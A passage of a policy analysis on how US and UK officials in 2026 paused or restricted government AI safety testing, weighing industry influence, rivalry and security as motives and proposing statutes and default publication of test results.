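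An AI safety institute can be close to the head of government and still publish, as Britain's does. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute continues to release evaluations of named models. The US center has moved closer to the head of government but has so far gained neither the right to publish nor a larger budget.

### The hold on British testing

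UK AISI has more than three times the staff of the US center and about eight times its budget, or almost six times by Transformer's count, which includes $5 million a year that the center gets from a government loan. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US center.

Neither institute can legally demand a model, though. The most important companies are American, so the US government can pressure them in ways the British government can't.

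In September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to a set of US organizations. On September 24, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

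Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official told Politico the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The claim about every model is hard to check. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI also submitted Astra for American review, and it is unclear from the reports which government tested it first.

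According to Kelly, the request covered models that the two companies had launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5. If so, the security argument is weaker than it sounds, because paying customers could already use those models. The argument still has some merit if the testers would have received versions without the usual safeguards.

By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the hold lasted 17 days. That count runs from Politico's story to a report in The Telegraph on October 11, so the hold may have been longer, and for Mythos 5.1 it had begun earlier. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with ending the hold.

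The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. According to The Indian Express, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Industry influence, rivalry or security?

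It is fairly well established that politicians overrode or sidelined the institutes in 2026, but their reasons are much less clear. They may have been doing what AI companies wanted, fighting each other for control, or protecting the country from dangerous models.

| Event | Industry influence | Rivalry | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns loses his post | Weak fit, since no company is known to have asked for it | Good fit with the administration's feud with Anthropic | Weak fit, since officials could have barred him from Anthropic's tests |
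| The center pauses its reports | Spares American companies bad publicity, though OpenAI had just asked for a stronger center | Good fit, since the order gave similar work to other agencies | Good reason to hide methods of attack, but not whole reports |
| Anthropic's models go offline | Hurts a leading American company, though a competitor may have gained | Good fit with Amazon's complaint and the earlier feud | Good fit if the weakness in Fable was serious |
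| Companies withhold models from UK AISI | Weak fit, since the companies lost free expert testing | Possible, but no report describes a dispute behind it | Best fit, especially for models not yet on sale |

The case for industry influence rests mostly on the administration's general attitude. Trump put off signing the June order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review instead of 30. In September he asked the companies to police themselves. Two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had shaped his AI policy. Transformer reports that their ally Ryan Baasch kept pushing for more industry-friendly terms after they stepped back.

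All this helps the industry, but nobody has shown that a company asked for the pause in publication or for control of the center. The case therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent and action by the industry. The president may simply believe that AI companies should be left alone.

Rivalry explains who gained control better than how they used it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury was too involved, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes Anthropic's models going offline to personality clashes. Amazon's role is ambiguous because it develops its own models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. These stories come largely from anonymous insiders, who often have a side in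 the dispute. Still, rivalry is the simplest explanation for the treatment of Burns and for a center with no permanent head that several senior officials wanted to manage.

The security explanation is more plausible than the administration's critics tend to allow. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. Reports on Chinese models that anyone can download reveal less, which may be why the center could still publish them. But officials said the pause would last while they implemented the June order. They finished the framework by August, and the Associated Press found in November that the center was still not publishing. Officials could say that implementation is continuing, but by November they had had months to write summaries that left out the dangerous details.

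Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This could happen even if every official involved is sincere.

It therefore seems most likely that rivalry caused the personnel changes and security concerns caused the British hold. The pause in publication is most worth investigating for industry influence, because American developers benefit from it and the stated reason for it has become less convincing. Records of who asked for the pause, and of any meetings with companies beforehand, would help answer this question more than further argument about motives.

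### What a law could protect

In mid-July, Transformer described two proposals in Congress for the US center. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. The House science committee had considered and amended that bill in late June. The more ambitious Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million and let the center license private auditors of AI models, but its sponsors had not introduced it. Their draft would also override state laws, and most Democrats' opposition to that had all but ended its chances in the current Congress. Nothing in the Associated Press's November account of the center suggests that either proposal had become law.

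A statute would make the center harder to abolish or rename, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed much in 2026. The FDA has had a firm legal basis for decades, and Sebelius overruled it anyway. Unless the statute also specified who may dismiss the director and what the center must publish, Burns could still have lost his post and officials could have paused the reports.

Moving the center out of NIST addresses a different problem. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which Transformer explains exists to promote economic growth. That goal can conflict with testing for danger, much as the duties of Japan's industry ministry conflicted before Fukushima. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, War or State departments. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department (the Pentagon's new name) had its own quarrel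 with Anthropic. More importantly, NIST didn't cause the events of 2026, and White House officials could still direct the center if it moved to another department.

Publishing test results by default would have made the most difference. The center could release a summary of each test after a fixed delay, unless a named official gave written reasons for withholding it. Congress could receive the withheld results in secret, as the five senators suggested for parts of the reply to their letter. Officials could still protect dangerous details, but everyone would know that a finding existed and who had withheld it. Budd's and Khanna's letters suggest such a rule could attract support from both parties.

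A court could also limit arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which the Commerce Department could, based on an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a judge to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. The department would then have to show its evidence, which it didn't do in June. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the bill would override state laws without replacing them with a strong enough federal standard.

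Even a British law compelling companies to share models might not have prevented the September hold, because an American company would have had to choose between obeying it and honoring its own government's request. Britain could have fined the company or kept the model off the British market, but neither penalty would have given UK AISI anything to test. An agreement between the two governments to test new models at the same time would address the problem more directly. Their institutes already have a memorandum of understanding on shared testing, and they worked together on Kimi K3 two months before the hold.
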